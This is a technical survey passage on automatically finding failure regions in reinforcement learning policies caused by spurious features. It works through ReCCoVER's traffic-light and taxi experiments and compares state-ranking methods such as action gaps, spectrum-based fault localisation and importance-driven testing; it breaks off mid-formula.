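# Automated discovery of failure regions in the state space of reinforcement learning policies

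## What a failure region is and how a spurious feature produces one

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by numerical rewards. Training can produce a program that earns a high score on average but still fails badly in one kind of situation. A failure region is a set of such situations that someone can describe, for instance "waiting at a red light while the car in front drives on", and that a better program would cope with. One cause of failure regions is a spurious feature, which is information that happened to go along with the right action during training but did not determine it. Developers want to find these regions before they deploy a system. They can examine the program's behaviour themselves, have an algorithm search a simulator, or combine the two.

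### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment. At every step, the agent receives the current state, which consists of the values of features (such as a position, a speed or the colour of a light), and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can simply read the rule off its parameters. The state space is the set of all states the agent could be in. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni et al., 2025) notes that this space is too large to test every state.

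An episode is one run of the task. In *DreamTest* (2026), a method for testing such agents, an episode ends when the agent completes the task, fails, or reaches a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the expected return. The worked examples in this section leave out discounting.

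The return, or total reward, is a poor way to judge a single run. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that every successful test in Cart Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, produces the same reward. Testers therefore add a test oracle, a rule that sorts each run into pass or fail, for instance by whether the car crashed in a driving task.

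A test also needs a starting point. Lin and colleagues use the initial configuration of the environment and change nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic. Betten and colleagues start from a chosen simulator state and also fix the randomness, which makes the run repeatable. A run passes through many states, so the state in which the policy chose wrongly may be far from the initial configuration.

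### A car at a traffic light

In *ReCCoVER*, which presents a method for detecting reliance on spurious features, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) use a task small enough to work through by hand. A car drives across a grid towards a goal, with another car ahead of it and a traffic light on the way. The state consists of the positions of both cars, the goal and the light, plus the light's colour and the current action of the car ahead. The car can either move forward or stay. Each step gives a reward of −1. Hitting the other car or running a red light gives −10 and ends the episode, while crossing the light correctly and reaching the goal each give +10.

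Suppose the car stands at a red light that will stay red for two more steps, and the goal lies three steps beyond the crossing. A policy that obeys the light waits twice (−2), crosses (−1 + 10) and drives on to the goal (−3 + 10), for a return of 14. A policy that ignores the light and copies the car ahead also gets 14 as long as that car obeys the light, so their scores cannot be used to tell them apart. If the car ahead runs the red light, the copying policy follows it, loses 1 for the step and 10 for the violation, and the episode ends with a return of −11.

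This failure barely changes the average score. If the car ahead runs the light in one episode out of a thousand, and all episodes are otherwise like this one, the copying policy averages 13.975 instead of 14. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) formalizes this by grouping cases by correct answer and by value of the spurious feature, then comparing the error in the worst group with the average error. The average error can be low even when the error in the worst group is very high. The agents in that work answer questions using tools. In training, the factual questions, which required a web search, carried a pair of answer tags. When the researchers appended the same tags to a mathematics question, the agent ran a web search although the question required code.

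To expose the copying policy, a tester has to break the link between the light and the car ahead. Waiting for this to happen by itself may take a thousand episodes, but the tester can instead intervene by forcing the car ahead to move while the light is red. Gajcin and Dusparic write such an intervention using the do-operator from causal inference, where do(f → v; s) means forcing feature f to the value v in state s. Forcing a feature cuts it off from its usual causes but keeps its effects in place. In this case, the light no longer controls the car ahead, but the car still leaves its cell empty when it moves.

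The probability that the light is green depends on whether we watch the car ahead cross or make it cross. Suppose the light is green half the time and the car ahead always obeys it. When an observer sees the car cross, the light is green with probability 1. If a tester makes the car cross at random moments, the probability is 0.5. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls the first case "seeing" and the second "doing". In ordinary training, the agent practises choosing its own actions but only watches the car ahead.

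### Why the answer has to be a region

Giving the developer a list of bad features would be simpler, and sometimes that is enough. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained in sunny California that learns to accelerate under a blue sky and fails in overcast Seattle. Sky colour does not make driving safe anywhere, so the developer can delete it from the inputs.

The action of the car ahead misleads the policy at a red light, but the policy needs it at a green light to avoid hitting a stopped car. The table gives the reward for a single step when the other car is directly in front and the next step would cross the light. The light-only policy drives when the light is green and has no access to the other car's current action.

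| Light | Car ahead | Copying policy | Light-only policy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | stays | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Red | moves | −11 | −1 | −1 |
| Green | moves | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| Green | stays | −1 | −11 | −1 |

Removing the other car's action from the inputs fixes the failure in the second row but causes one in the fourth. A more cautious policy that uses only the light could wait for a gap and lose a step or two instead of crashing. The useful finding specifies where to ignore the feature as well as which feature to ignore. Here, the policy should ignore the action of the car ahead when the light is red. Gajcin and Dusparic give a medical parallel in which a system that assigns treatment should ignore arm pain in a patient with a heart attack but consider it in a patient with an injured arm.

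The failing cases may not have a short description. Lin and colleagues found two main patterns in the starting configurations on which their agents failed, solid blocks and isolated points. A block can be described in a sentence, but isolated points are hard to describe except by listing them.

### Measuring the harm

The table already contains the measure. Take the policy under test, π, and train a set of feature-subset policies for comparison, each with access to only some of the features. Call such a policy π_G, where G is the subset it receives (the full set may be one of the subsets). Let R(s, π) be the return that π collects over the next k steps from state s. The harm of π's reliance on its features at s is then

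H(s) = max over G of R(s, π_G) − R(s, π)

and the failure region is the set of states where H(s) exceeds a threshold τ that the tester picks.

At a red light with the car ahead moving, the copying policy with k = 1 earns −11 and the best alternative earns −1, so H is 10. H is 0 in the other three rows. For the light-only policy, H is 10 at a green light with the car ahead standing still, and 0 elsewhere. The two policies have different failure regions, even though the task and the features are the same.

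The first figure is larger over a whole episode. After the car ahead has run the light and gone, a policy that reads the light still collects its 14 points while the copying policy ends at −11, so H is 25. A threshold therefore means little unless the report also gives k. In this task, a τ of 5 would exclude states in which copying only wastes a step, such as when the car ahead dawdles with an empty cell behind it, and keep states in which copying makes the policy run a light.

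The definition generalises the test in ReCCoVER. Gajcin and Dusparic start from a critical state, chosen because the decision there matters a lot, and force one feature to a new value. They report a problem if some feature-subset policy then earns a significantly higher return than the tested policy. They say the threshold for a significant difference can depend on the task. H(s) measures this gap in any state, whether the simulator reached it on its own or the tester forced it.

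The definition has two weaknesses. First, the maximum is taken only over trained policies, so H can miss harm that a better comparison policy would have revealed. Second, a higher return does not always mean a better run. Suppose an intervention moves the goal behind the agent's car, which cannot reverse. A policy that waits behind another, stationary car until the 200-step limit earns −200, whereas a policy that rams the stationary car at once earns −11. H is then 189, with the crash treated as the better run. The tester should count a state only if the run with the higher return also passes the oracle.

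### Failures that are not causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on a spurious feature instead of the feature that determines the right action. A policy can also fail in a state because no action would have worked there, or because it had too little training in that part of the state space.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines the impossible cases as unsafe states, from which no policy can guarantee avoiding failure. The set of unsafe states is a property of the task, so it is not evidence against the policy. Betten and colleagues likewise conclude that a test that cannot be passed gives no information about the policy's quality. H already handles most of these states, because every feature-subset policy fails there too and the difference stays near zero.

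Such cases can make up a good share of the failures a search finds. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested a rule-based driving program at a simulated crossing. When the other cars behaved in varied ways, 15,000 runs produced 235 collisions. The researchers rewound each collision by two seconds and tried again, first with other settings of the same program and then, if that failed, with a separate collision-avoiding policy. New settings avoided 102 of the collisions, and the separate policy avoided another 53. The researchers counted the remaining 80, about a third, as unavoidable.

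That 80 is better read as an upper bound, because they tried 100 settings and one alternative policy per collision, and another policy might have avoided the collision. A single passing run proves that a failure was avoidable, but no number of failing runs proves that it was unavoidable. Schmalz and Jain's algorithms can settle the question because they work on a complete, finite model of the environment, which a tester with a driving simulator seldom has. Schmalz and Jain also locate the error more exactly, at what they call a fault, the step by which a policy goes from a safe state to an unsafe one. Because a car has momentum, the fault comes some time before the impact, so the failure region belongs around the state where the fault occurs.

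Lack of training is harder to separate from causal confusion. If the training episodes never put the goal in one corner of the grid, the network's choices there are close to arbitrary, and more episodes in that corner would fix this without any change to the features. H may well be high in that corner because one of the feature-subset policies happened to get more practice there, so a high H alone does not establish causal confusion. The traffic example has stronger evidence, because the failure depends on what the car ahead does. The copying policy has waited at red lights many times, and it waits again as soon as the tester sets the car ahead back to standing still.

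The two causes also overlap, because a policy determines which states the agent visits in training. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one of their mazes, the agent receives a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of that colour at the far end. Once it always takes one route for green and another for purple, its position reveals the colour, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from runs of the current policy, could no longer pick the right goal.

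The agents' return on the icy maze rose at first and then fell once they had committed to their routes, so they had been able to cope with the displaced positions and then lost the ability. Lack of practice does not explain that loss, though lack of recent practice might. The decline did not appear when random actions replaced the agent's own 20 per cent of the time. DQN, which learns from stored experience, did well with a store of 100,000 past experiences and got worse with one of 10,000. These are toy mazes, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic settings. Testers should still expect some failures to involve both a spurious correlation and a lack of practice, because the states where a correlation breaks are usually states the policy has hardly visited.

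### Where the term comes from, and the order of the work

The term causal confusion comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to reproduce an expert's recorded decisions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a driving network whose input includes the dashboard. The network learns to brake only when the brake indicator is lit, although braking turns the indicator on. In reinforcement learning there is no expert, and the agent's own behaviour can help create the misleading correlation. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop between the policy and its observations.

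For a given policy, the search for failure regions goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose the states or starting configurations to test.
2. Search among them for runs that the oracle counts as failures.
3. Set aside the failures that no policy could have avoided, and test by intervention whether a spurious feature caused the others.
4. Describe the failing states as a region, and check the description against states that played no part in drawing it up.
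5. Measure how much of the state space, the features and the possible interventions the tests have examined.

An expert or an algorithm can do any of these steps. Gajcin and Dusparic automated the detection of causal confusion but extracted the region by hand.

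## Finding a region partly by hand: the ReCCoVER procedure

ReCCoVER starts from a trained policy and its value function, which estimates the return the policy will collect from each state. The tester also supplies the features and a list of feature subsets. The procedure produces a region of the state space and the feature subset that a policy should use there.

### How the procedure works

For their critical states, Gajcin and Dusparic use the local maxima of the value function, which is one definition among several. A state s qualifies if

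V(s) > V(s′) for every state s′ that the agent can reach from s with one action.

In the traffic example, with a green light and the goal three steps beyond the crossing, the value is 15 one cell before the light and 16 at the light. It drops to 7 once the car has crossed and collected the reward, rises to 9 one step from the goal, and ends at 0. The value peaks just before each of the two rewards. An implementation of the rule has to exclude s from the comparison, because staying in place can leave the state unchanged and no value is greater than itself.

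The next step is to train a comparison policy for every feature subset on the list. Gajcin and Dusparic train a single network to act as all of them, an idea they take from de Haan and colleagues' work on imitation learning. The network receives the state, with every hidden feature set to zero, followed by a string of ones and zeros that encodes the subset with one digit per feature. A task with five features therefore needs ten inputs. Without the string, the network could not distinguish a hidden feature from one whose actual value is zero. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a subset at random and hides the other features until the episode ends. It stores the experience along with the subset and updates the network using stored experience from that same subset. After training, the tester can obtain a policy that ignores the current action of the car ahead by feeding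 in the string that hides that feature.

The algorithm then builds alternative environments, each starting from a critical state with a single feature forced to a new value. For example, if the critical state has a green light and the car ahead is moving, forcing the light to red produces a red light with the car ahead still moving, which never occurs in ordinary runs as long as that car obeys the law.

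To limit the number of runs, the algorithm keeps an intervention only if the resulting state is novel. The novelty score is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state occurs in a sample of the policy's ordinary runs, or 1 if it does not occur. Gajcin and Dusparic set the threshold at 0.9, so the filter keeps only states that occur at most once, because a state that occurs twice scores 0.71.

Starting from each alternative environment, the algorithm runs the tested policy and every comparison policy for k steps. It reports causal confusion if a comparison policy earns significantly more reward than the tested policy. Gajcin and Dusparic assume tasks in which a failure brings a large negative reward, which makes the difference in reward easy to detect.

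A person then reads the detections, writes down the region they seem to belong to, and assigns that region the features of the winning comparison policy. To check the proposal, Gajcin and Dusparic train a new policy that relies on those features inside the region and on the old ones outside it. Wherever the policy should ignore a feature, they replace that feature's value with a random one during training, so that using it doesn't improve the policy's performance.

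### The two experiments

In the taxi task, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at their destination. It loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for the pick-up and 20 for completing the task. The state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location, the destination and a descriptor of the passenger, which Gajcin and Dusparic added and which strongly predicts the destination. They created the confusion by giving the policy random values for the destination during training, which forced it to use the descriptor. In the traffic task they randomized the colour of the light, which forced the policy to follow the car ahead.

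They then ran the procedure on each confused policy and again on the retrained one. Gajcin and Dusparic report these figures:

| | Taxi, confused | Taxi, retrained | Traffic, confused | Traffic, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes sampled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steps in the sample | 920 | 916 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Critical states | 16 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Alternative environments per critical state (average) | 8.81 | 8.43 | 14 | 15 |
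| Critical states with confusion detected | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The confused taxi policy took 9.2 steps per episode and the retrained one 9.16, so ordinary runs hardly distinguished them, but the interventions did. The procedure flagged four states, one for each possible destination, in which the taxi had arrived and was about to drop off the passenger. When the algorithm moved the destination elsewhere in these states, the comparison policy without the descriptor did much better than the tested policy. The procedure flagged no states in which the taxi was about to pick up a passenger. Gajcin and Dusparic defined the region as all states with the passenger on board. The new policy used every feature except the descriptor inside this region and kept the confused policy's features (all except the destination) outside it.

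In the traffic task, the procedure flagged the state at the light, in the alternative environment where the light is red and the car ahead drives on. The tested policy followed it and the comparison policy without the other car's action stopped. No confusion appeared one step from the goal, where the light no longer matters. Gajcin and Dusparic drew the region as "the agent is at a red light" and had the new policy ignore the other car's action there. Elsewhere it ignored the colour of the light. (Readers who check the paper should go by its descriptions in words, because its binary strings for this task vary between six and seven digits.)

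If a region's definition includes the colour of the light, a policy can only detect that it has entered the region by reading the colour. Gajcin and Dusparic say they randomized the colour only while the car was not directly at the light, so the policy could still read it where needed.

### What people did by hand

Gajcin and Dusparic checked the critical states themselves and confirmed that each one came just before a reward. This is quick with 18 states in total, but it requires knowing where the rewards are.

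They also used only four of the 32 possible subsets of the taxi task's five features, and three of the 64 subsets of the traffic task's six. A subset had to let a policy learn at least part of the task. In the taxi task, a policy needs the two coordinates and the passenger's location to fetch anyone, which leaves two optional features and 2² = 4 combinations. The traffic list is harder to derive from this criterion. It contains the full set, the set without the colour of the light and the set without the other car's action. But a car that can only drive forward or wait hardly needs the position of the goal, so a subset without the goal should have qualified too. The list leaves out, one at a time, only the two features involved in the planted confusion. A tester who does not already suspect a feature would have to try many more subsets.

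Drawing the region took the most judgement. With the passenger on board, the taxi can be in any of 25 cells with any of four destinations, giving 100 combinations before counting the descriptor. The four detections cover the four combinations in which the taxi is already at its destination. The researchers included the other 96 because they understood that a taxi needs its destination for the whole trip. They were surely right, but no test started from any of those states, because none was a local maximum. In the traffic task, they extended a single detection to every state at a red light.

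Gajcin and Dusparic call the work preliminary and exploratory, and say the process should ideally be automated, with "problematic state subspaces directly extracted". They also want to automate the check of the critical states.

### What the detections can support

Gajcin and Dusparic planted the confusion, so they knew the right answer before they ran the procedure. Their experiments are a good first check that the procedure can find this kind of fault, but they don't measure how often it would miss faults or raise false alarms on normally trained policies. The planted fault is also unusually clear-cut, because the confused taxi policy never had a working destination feature in training and had to rely completely on the descriptor. A policy with access to both features may use a mixture of them, which would make the differences in return smaller and less consistent. Confusion does occur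 without planting, as Suau and colleagues found in their mazes. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, on which ReCCoVER builds, also demonstrates it in agents that learn by their own trial and error and explore too little.

The drop to zero detections after retraining is weaker evidence than it looks, especially in the traffic task. The retrained traffic policy had only one critical state, and Gajcin and Dusparic do not say which of the original two it was. If it was the state next to the goal, nobody tested the new policy at the light. They also changed the training environment so that the car ahead sometimes ran the red light, and this experience could have fixed the policy without any change to its features. The novelty filter may also have removed the test that exposed the first policy. This would have happened if the sample of ordinary runs came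 from the changed environment and included a red light with a moving car more than once. Rerunning the original alternative environments on the new policy would settle these doubts. The taxi result is stronger, with 16 critical states both times and no reported change of environment. It would be more convincing if Gajcin and Dusparic had reported returns for the old and new policies on cases not used to draw the region.

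A comparison policy can also outperform the tested policy for reasons unrelated to the feature it lacks. In the taxi task, the comparison network had a hidden layer of 512 units, against 256 for the tested policy, and a store of 320,000 past experiences, against 10,000. Four subsets shared the larger store, which leaves about 80,000 experiences each. Both networks learn with DQN, which did worse with a small store in the mazes of Suau and colleagues, so the size of the store alone might explain part of such a performance gap. The traffic networks are better matched, since both have 512 units and a store of 80,000.

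The comparison network contains a control for this. One of its policies receives all the features and has the same size and kind of training as the policies that lack one. If the policy without the descriptor beats the tested policy but does no better than this full-feature policy, hiding the descriptor has made no difference, and the tested policy may have had worse training. Gajcin and Dusparic do not report how the full-feature policy did. The control is imperfect because all the comparison policies share one set of weights, so an update for one feature subset can change how the other policies behave.

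When every comparison policy fails, ReCCoVER reports no confusion, on the assumption that the intervention made the task impossible. But the comparison policies may also fail because they share a fault. Suppose a policy had learned to rely on the position of the car ahead instead of that car's current action. All three subsets in the traffic task include that position, so all three comparison policies could have learned to do the same. To tell a shared fault from an impossible task, the tester needs some other policy, such as a hand-written controller.

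The results also depend heavily on the horizon k, which Gajcin and Dusparic set to three steps in the taxi task and one in the traffic task. One step is enough when running a red light brings an immediate penalty, but it would miss the harm when a car with momentum brakes too late. The taxi results show a milder version of this problem. If the algorithm changes the destination just before a pick-up, the confused policy will later drive to the wrong place, but the loss comes after the three steps, so the algorithm doesn't flag the state. A longer horizon would flag it, even though picking up the passenger is the right action there. Raising k therefore catches more delayed harm but makes it harder to tell which decision was wrong.

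Three steps may also be too few to complete a taxi trip. In the standard version of the task, driving from one stop to another and dropping off the passenger takes at least four steps, so no policy could earn the 20 points at the new destination in time, and a policy that drives the right way collects −3. The confused policy can do significantly worse only if dropping the passenger in the wrong place carries a penalty. The standard task deducts 10 points for this. Gajcin and Dusparic do not list that penalty among their rewards, but their four detections seem to depend on it.

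### What it would cost on a larger task

Running the tests takes little simulation. The taxi experiment ran five policies for three steps each in about 141 alternative environments (16 × 8.81), for a total of roughly 2,100 simulated steps. The traffic experiment needed 112 steps.

The number of single interventions also grows slowly. N features with M values each give N × M interventions per critical state, so 20 features with 10 values give 200. But single interventions miss any failure that needs two features to change at once, and testing all pairs in the same task would take 19,000 interventions per critical state.

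The main obstacle is the number of feature subsets, which is 2^N for N features. Twenty features give 1,048,576 subsets, so a training run of a million episodes would draw each about once on average. Training one network for all the subsets avoids a separate run for each, but it only works if the network can generalize to subsets it was not trained on. De Haan and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They trained such networks on Atari games with 30 to 50 features, drawing subsets uniformly, and in two of the three games the resulting policies matched those trained without the misleading feature. But they used imitation learning, which gives the network a correct answer for every example, whereas ReCCoVER uses DQN, which has to learn from rewards, and nobody has shown that its version works with that many features.

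De Haan and colleagues also avoid running every policy. They try a few subsets of the features, record the returns and fit a linear regression that gives each feature a weight. This took tens of episodes on two standard control tasks. They wanted one set of features to use throughout the task, whereas ReCCoVER would need a separate regression for each alternative environment. A linear score also cannot represent a pair of features when either one is enough on its own, as is the case for the taxi's destination and descriptor until an intervention separates them.

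All of this assumes that each input represents a single feature. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of a control task so that each mixed several features, the reward after their search fell from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 in a variant that queried an expert. A policy that works from camera images would first need a method for turning pixels into separate features.

Computing Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among its features, involves the same exponential growth. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) describes how early work retrained the model for every subset, while later work averages the existing model's output over possible values of the hidden features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to estimate those outputs from partly hidden inputs. Averaging needs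 no retraining, but it cannot replace ReCCoVER's comparison policies. If a tester hides the other car's action from the copying policy by averaging over it, the policy still does not obey the light, because it never learned what the light means. Only a policy trained without the other car's action can show that the failure was avoidable.

### Later work

No published successor appears to extract the region automatically. In her doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gajcin lists ReCCoVER among early exploratory projects that informed the thesis but are not part of it. The thesis is about explaining an agent's decisions to users by showing them alternative situations.

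*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), the closest follow-up by the same authors, looks at single failures. It takes a run that ended in failure and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for small changes to the agent's last few actions that would have prevented it. The developer has to define failure beforehand. In tests on 247 crashes in a highway simulator and 62 dead plants in a farming simulator, ACTER found fixes for 89 and 100 per cent respectively. One baseline, which changed a single action linked to a local maximum of the value function, found fixes for only 44 and 21 per cent. This casts some doubt on local maxima as the place to look for faults, although the comparison is uneven because ACTER could change several actions. ACTER does not group the failures or describe what they have in common.

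Other researchers have tried to prevent the confusion during training. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) perturbs the hidden factors that make features correlate, so far only in tasks with few state variables. Suau shows that the advantage function, which scores an action relative to the average for its state, weakens spurious correlations that arise from the agent's own behavior. A developer who uses either method still has to check whether the resulting policy has a failure region.

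Automatic descriptions exist for related problems. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) traces a failed episode to concepts inside the robot's network, and a language model writes the diagnosis. In one example, the robot decided to close its gripper before its network represented the bowl as within reach. Each diagnosis covers only one episode. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) comes closer to describing a region. It runs the policy and learns rules from the resulting state-action pairs, in the form "if these features have these values, the policy takes this action", keeping only rules that are accurate and apply often enough. The rules describe what the policy usually does, but the method doesn't test whether a spurious feature causes that behaviour. The same kind of learner could in principle be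 trained on ReCCoVER's detections, but ReCCoVER flagged only four states in one task and one in the other, which is far too few to learn from. Automating the last step would first require testing many more states than the local maxima.

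## Choosing which states to test

A tester who wants to start from more states than ReCCoVER's local maxima still cannot try every state and must choose which to test first. The usual principle is to begin where a wrong decision would do the most harm. That harm is hard to estimate, especially if the estimate comes from the policy under test.

### The gap between action values

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN among them, learn an action value Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The simplest measure of how much a decision matters is the gap between the best and worst of these values:

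I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this notion of state importance to work by Clouse in 1996.

Two invented states in the traffic task show how the gap differs from the local-maximum rule. In one, the agent's car is one step from the goal. In the other, a car has stopped directly in front of the agent's car and will drive off after one step, leaving the agent three steps from the goal.

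| State | Value of driving | Value of staying | Value of the state | Highest value among next states | Local maximum? | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the goal | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| Behind a stopped car | −11 | 6 | 6 | 7 | no | 17 |

The local-maximum rule picks the state next to the goal, where a mistake wastes one step, and misses the near-collision. Waiting behind the stopped car incurs a one-step penalty, so the next state is worth 7 and the present one only 6. More generally, without discounting, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. If the expected immediate reward is zero or negative, at least one possible next state must be worth at least as much as the present one. The rule can therefore select only states where the policy's expected immediate reward is positive. This conflicts with the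 example Gajcin and Dusparic use to motivate their search for critical states, a car in a near-collision. ReCCoVER reached the red light only because it started from a green one and changed the colour.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the action gap to choose video clips to help people judge an agent. Its algorithm runs 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and keeps five clips around the states with the largest gaps. Forty participants were better at picking the stronger of two agents with these clips than with randomly chosen ones (odds ratio 2.38). Because the states with the largest gaps can closely resemble each other, Amir and Amir also tried a variant in which a new state competes only with the most similar state already in the summary. This variant made the two weakest agents easier to tell apart, and participants often cited a clip in which the ghosts caught the weaker one. Similarity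 is also a problem for testers, since the hundred highest-ranked states may all be versions of one situation.

The action gap has a more serious weakness when the failure comes from causal confusion. Suppose the copying policy's network ignores the colour of the light. At a red light with the car ahead moving, it will give the same values as at a green light, 16 for driving and 15 for waiting. For a driver who reads the light, waiting is worth 14 and driving −11, so the gap should be 25. The network's gap is 1, so the same confusion that causes the failure also puts the state near the bottom of the list.

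Amir and Amir recognize a milder form of this problem, in which weak agents may not identify the states people consider important. They suggest combining assessments from several agents. Betten and colleagues similarly use several policies to select difficult test cases that at least one policy has solved. Amir and Amir also warn that the gap depends on which actions are available. If a car can steer off the road at any moment, the worst action in every state is very bad, so the gap is large everywhere.

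A tester with a simulator can directly measure how much mistakes reduce an agent's reward. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the criticality of a state as the expected drop in reward if the agent takes n consecutive random actions before returning to its policy. Measuring this takes many runs, so the method uses a proxy that requires less computation to estimate the safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take without losing too much reward. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5 per cent of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47 per cent of the agent's losses, about nine times the share expected from a random choice.

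### Replacing actions and counting failures

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, rank states without looking inside the policy. They borrow a debugging technique called spectrum-based fault localisation, which treats a line of code as suspicious if failing tests execute it more often than passing tests do. They run the policy many times and sometimes replace its action in a newly reached state with a default, such as repeating the previous action. The test oracle can be as simple as checking whether the run earned more than a set reward. If runs fail much more often when the action in a state has been replaced, the decision in that state matters.

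They combine four scoring formulas. One of them, the Ochiai score, can be written for this purpose as

score(s) = F_r / √((F_r + F_k)(F_r + P_r))

where F_r and P_r are the numbers of failing and passing runs that replaced the action in s, and F_k is the number of failing runs that kept it. Suppose 100 runs visit s and half of them replace the action. If 40 of those 50 runs fail, against 10 of the 50 that kept the action, the score is 40/√(50 × 50) = 0.8. If half the runs fail either way, it is 0.5. Anyone implementing the method should note that the paper's definitions give the kept action the role that the replaced action has here. Taken literally, they turn the ranking upside down.

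Reversing the ranking by importance may be more useful for finding failures, because it puts states at the top where the policy's own action is associated with failure. For example, when the copying policy is waiting at a red light and the car ahead drives off, the default action of continuing to wait is right and the policy's own action is wrong. A ranking by importance would place this state at the bottom, since replacing the policy's action prevents the failure. Pouget and colleagues tested only the ranking by importance, so this use of the reversed ranking remains speculative. It would also require runs in which the other car breaks the law, which replacing the agent's actions cannot produce.

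To check their ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept the policy's own action in the top-ranked states and used the default action everywhere else. In Cart Pole, they had to keep the policy's action in 31 per cent of the states to recover 90 per cent of the original reward, compared with 65 per cent of the states under a random ranking. In six of 23 Atari games, the reward never reached that level, even with the policy's action restored in every ranked state, because the runs had missed too many states.

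The method needs repeated visits to the same state, so in large tasks it has to merge similar states. For Atari, Pouget and colleagues converted the images to greyscale and shrank them to 18 × 14 pixels. The merging has to preserve the features that might be involved in a failure. For example, a red light and a green one could look the same in greyscale, so states that differ only in the light's colour would be merged.

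High importance also doesn't mean that the policy is likely to be wrong. When Pouget and colleagues compared a strong and a weak Cart Pole policy, the two chose the same action in 80 per cent of the most important tenth of states. They differed mostly in lower-ranked states, perhaps because training corrects the most serious mistakes first. *I Don't Think So* (2021) raises the same concern about HIGHLIGHTS, whose summaries can make two agents look alike even if their overall ability differs greatly. It therefore makes sense to test some lower-ranked states too. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) score groups of states instead of single states, which they argue describes importance more accurately.

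### Generating states that no run has visited

All of these rankings take their states from runs. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) instead generate new states in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They record 10,000 frames from an agent that takes an occasional random action, then train a network that compresses each frame into 100 numbers and reconstructs it from them. Training penalizes errors most in the parts of the image that affect the agent's choice, such as the ball in Pong, and also requires the agent to respond to the reconstruction as it did to the original.

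A search then adjusts the 100 numbers until the image has a property the tester has chosen, which can be a large gap between the best and worst action values, a low value for even the best action, or a high value for one specific action. The numbers also have to stay close to the distribution the network was trained on, or the images tend to look nothing like the game.

For each action in the submarine game Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for images in which the agent valued that action highly. Many of the images showed low oxygen, whichever action they were searching for, although only going up makes sense when oxygen is running out. They concluded that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and suffocation was indeed its main cause of death in ordinary runs.

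Rupprecht and colleagues also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully, then generated images of situations in which the agent predicted a low return. The images showed other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned to recognize this danger. In a second simulator, where pedestrians looked at their phones instead of watching for traffic, the agent ran people over.

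The missing images are a useful reason for suspicion but weak evidence by themselves. The image generator learned from frames recorded while the agent drove. If those frames came from the simulator with careful pedestrians, they would have contained few or no near-collisions with people, and the generator might have been unable to draw one for any agent, even a safe one. The second simulator provided stronger evidence, but a person had to notice what was missing before anyone knew to run that test.

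The method also produces an image, not a state from which a simulator can start a run, so someone has to reconstruct the situation by hand. Image quality varies between games. An agent playing Pong scored 14 with both real and reconstructed frames, but in Q*bert the score fell from 64 with real frames to 31 with reconstructed ones. The images do go beyond the recorded frames, though, and in 73 per cent of them more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the closest recorded frame.

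### Importance-driven testing

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, calculate importance from a model of the environment, so the ranking does not depend on what the policy has learned to value. Their method needs three inputs:

- a finite Markov decision process, which lists every state, every action and the probability of each next state
- a deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in the same state
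- a safety objective, such as "avoid the lava with probability at least δ".

The tester also sets a time horizon, which can be infinite.

For every state, the algorithm calculates two probabilities of staying safe. The optimistic estimate, e_opt(s), assumes the safest possible action in every state where the policy's choice is still unknown. The pessimistic estimate, e_pes(s), assumes the most dangerous one. The importance of a state is

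rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′)]

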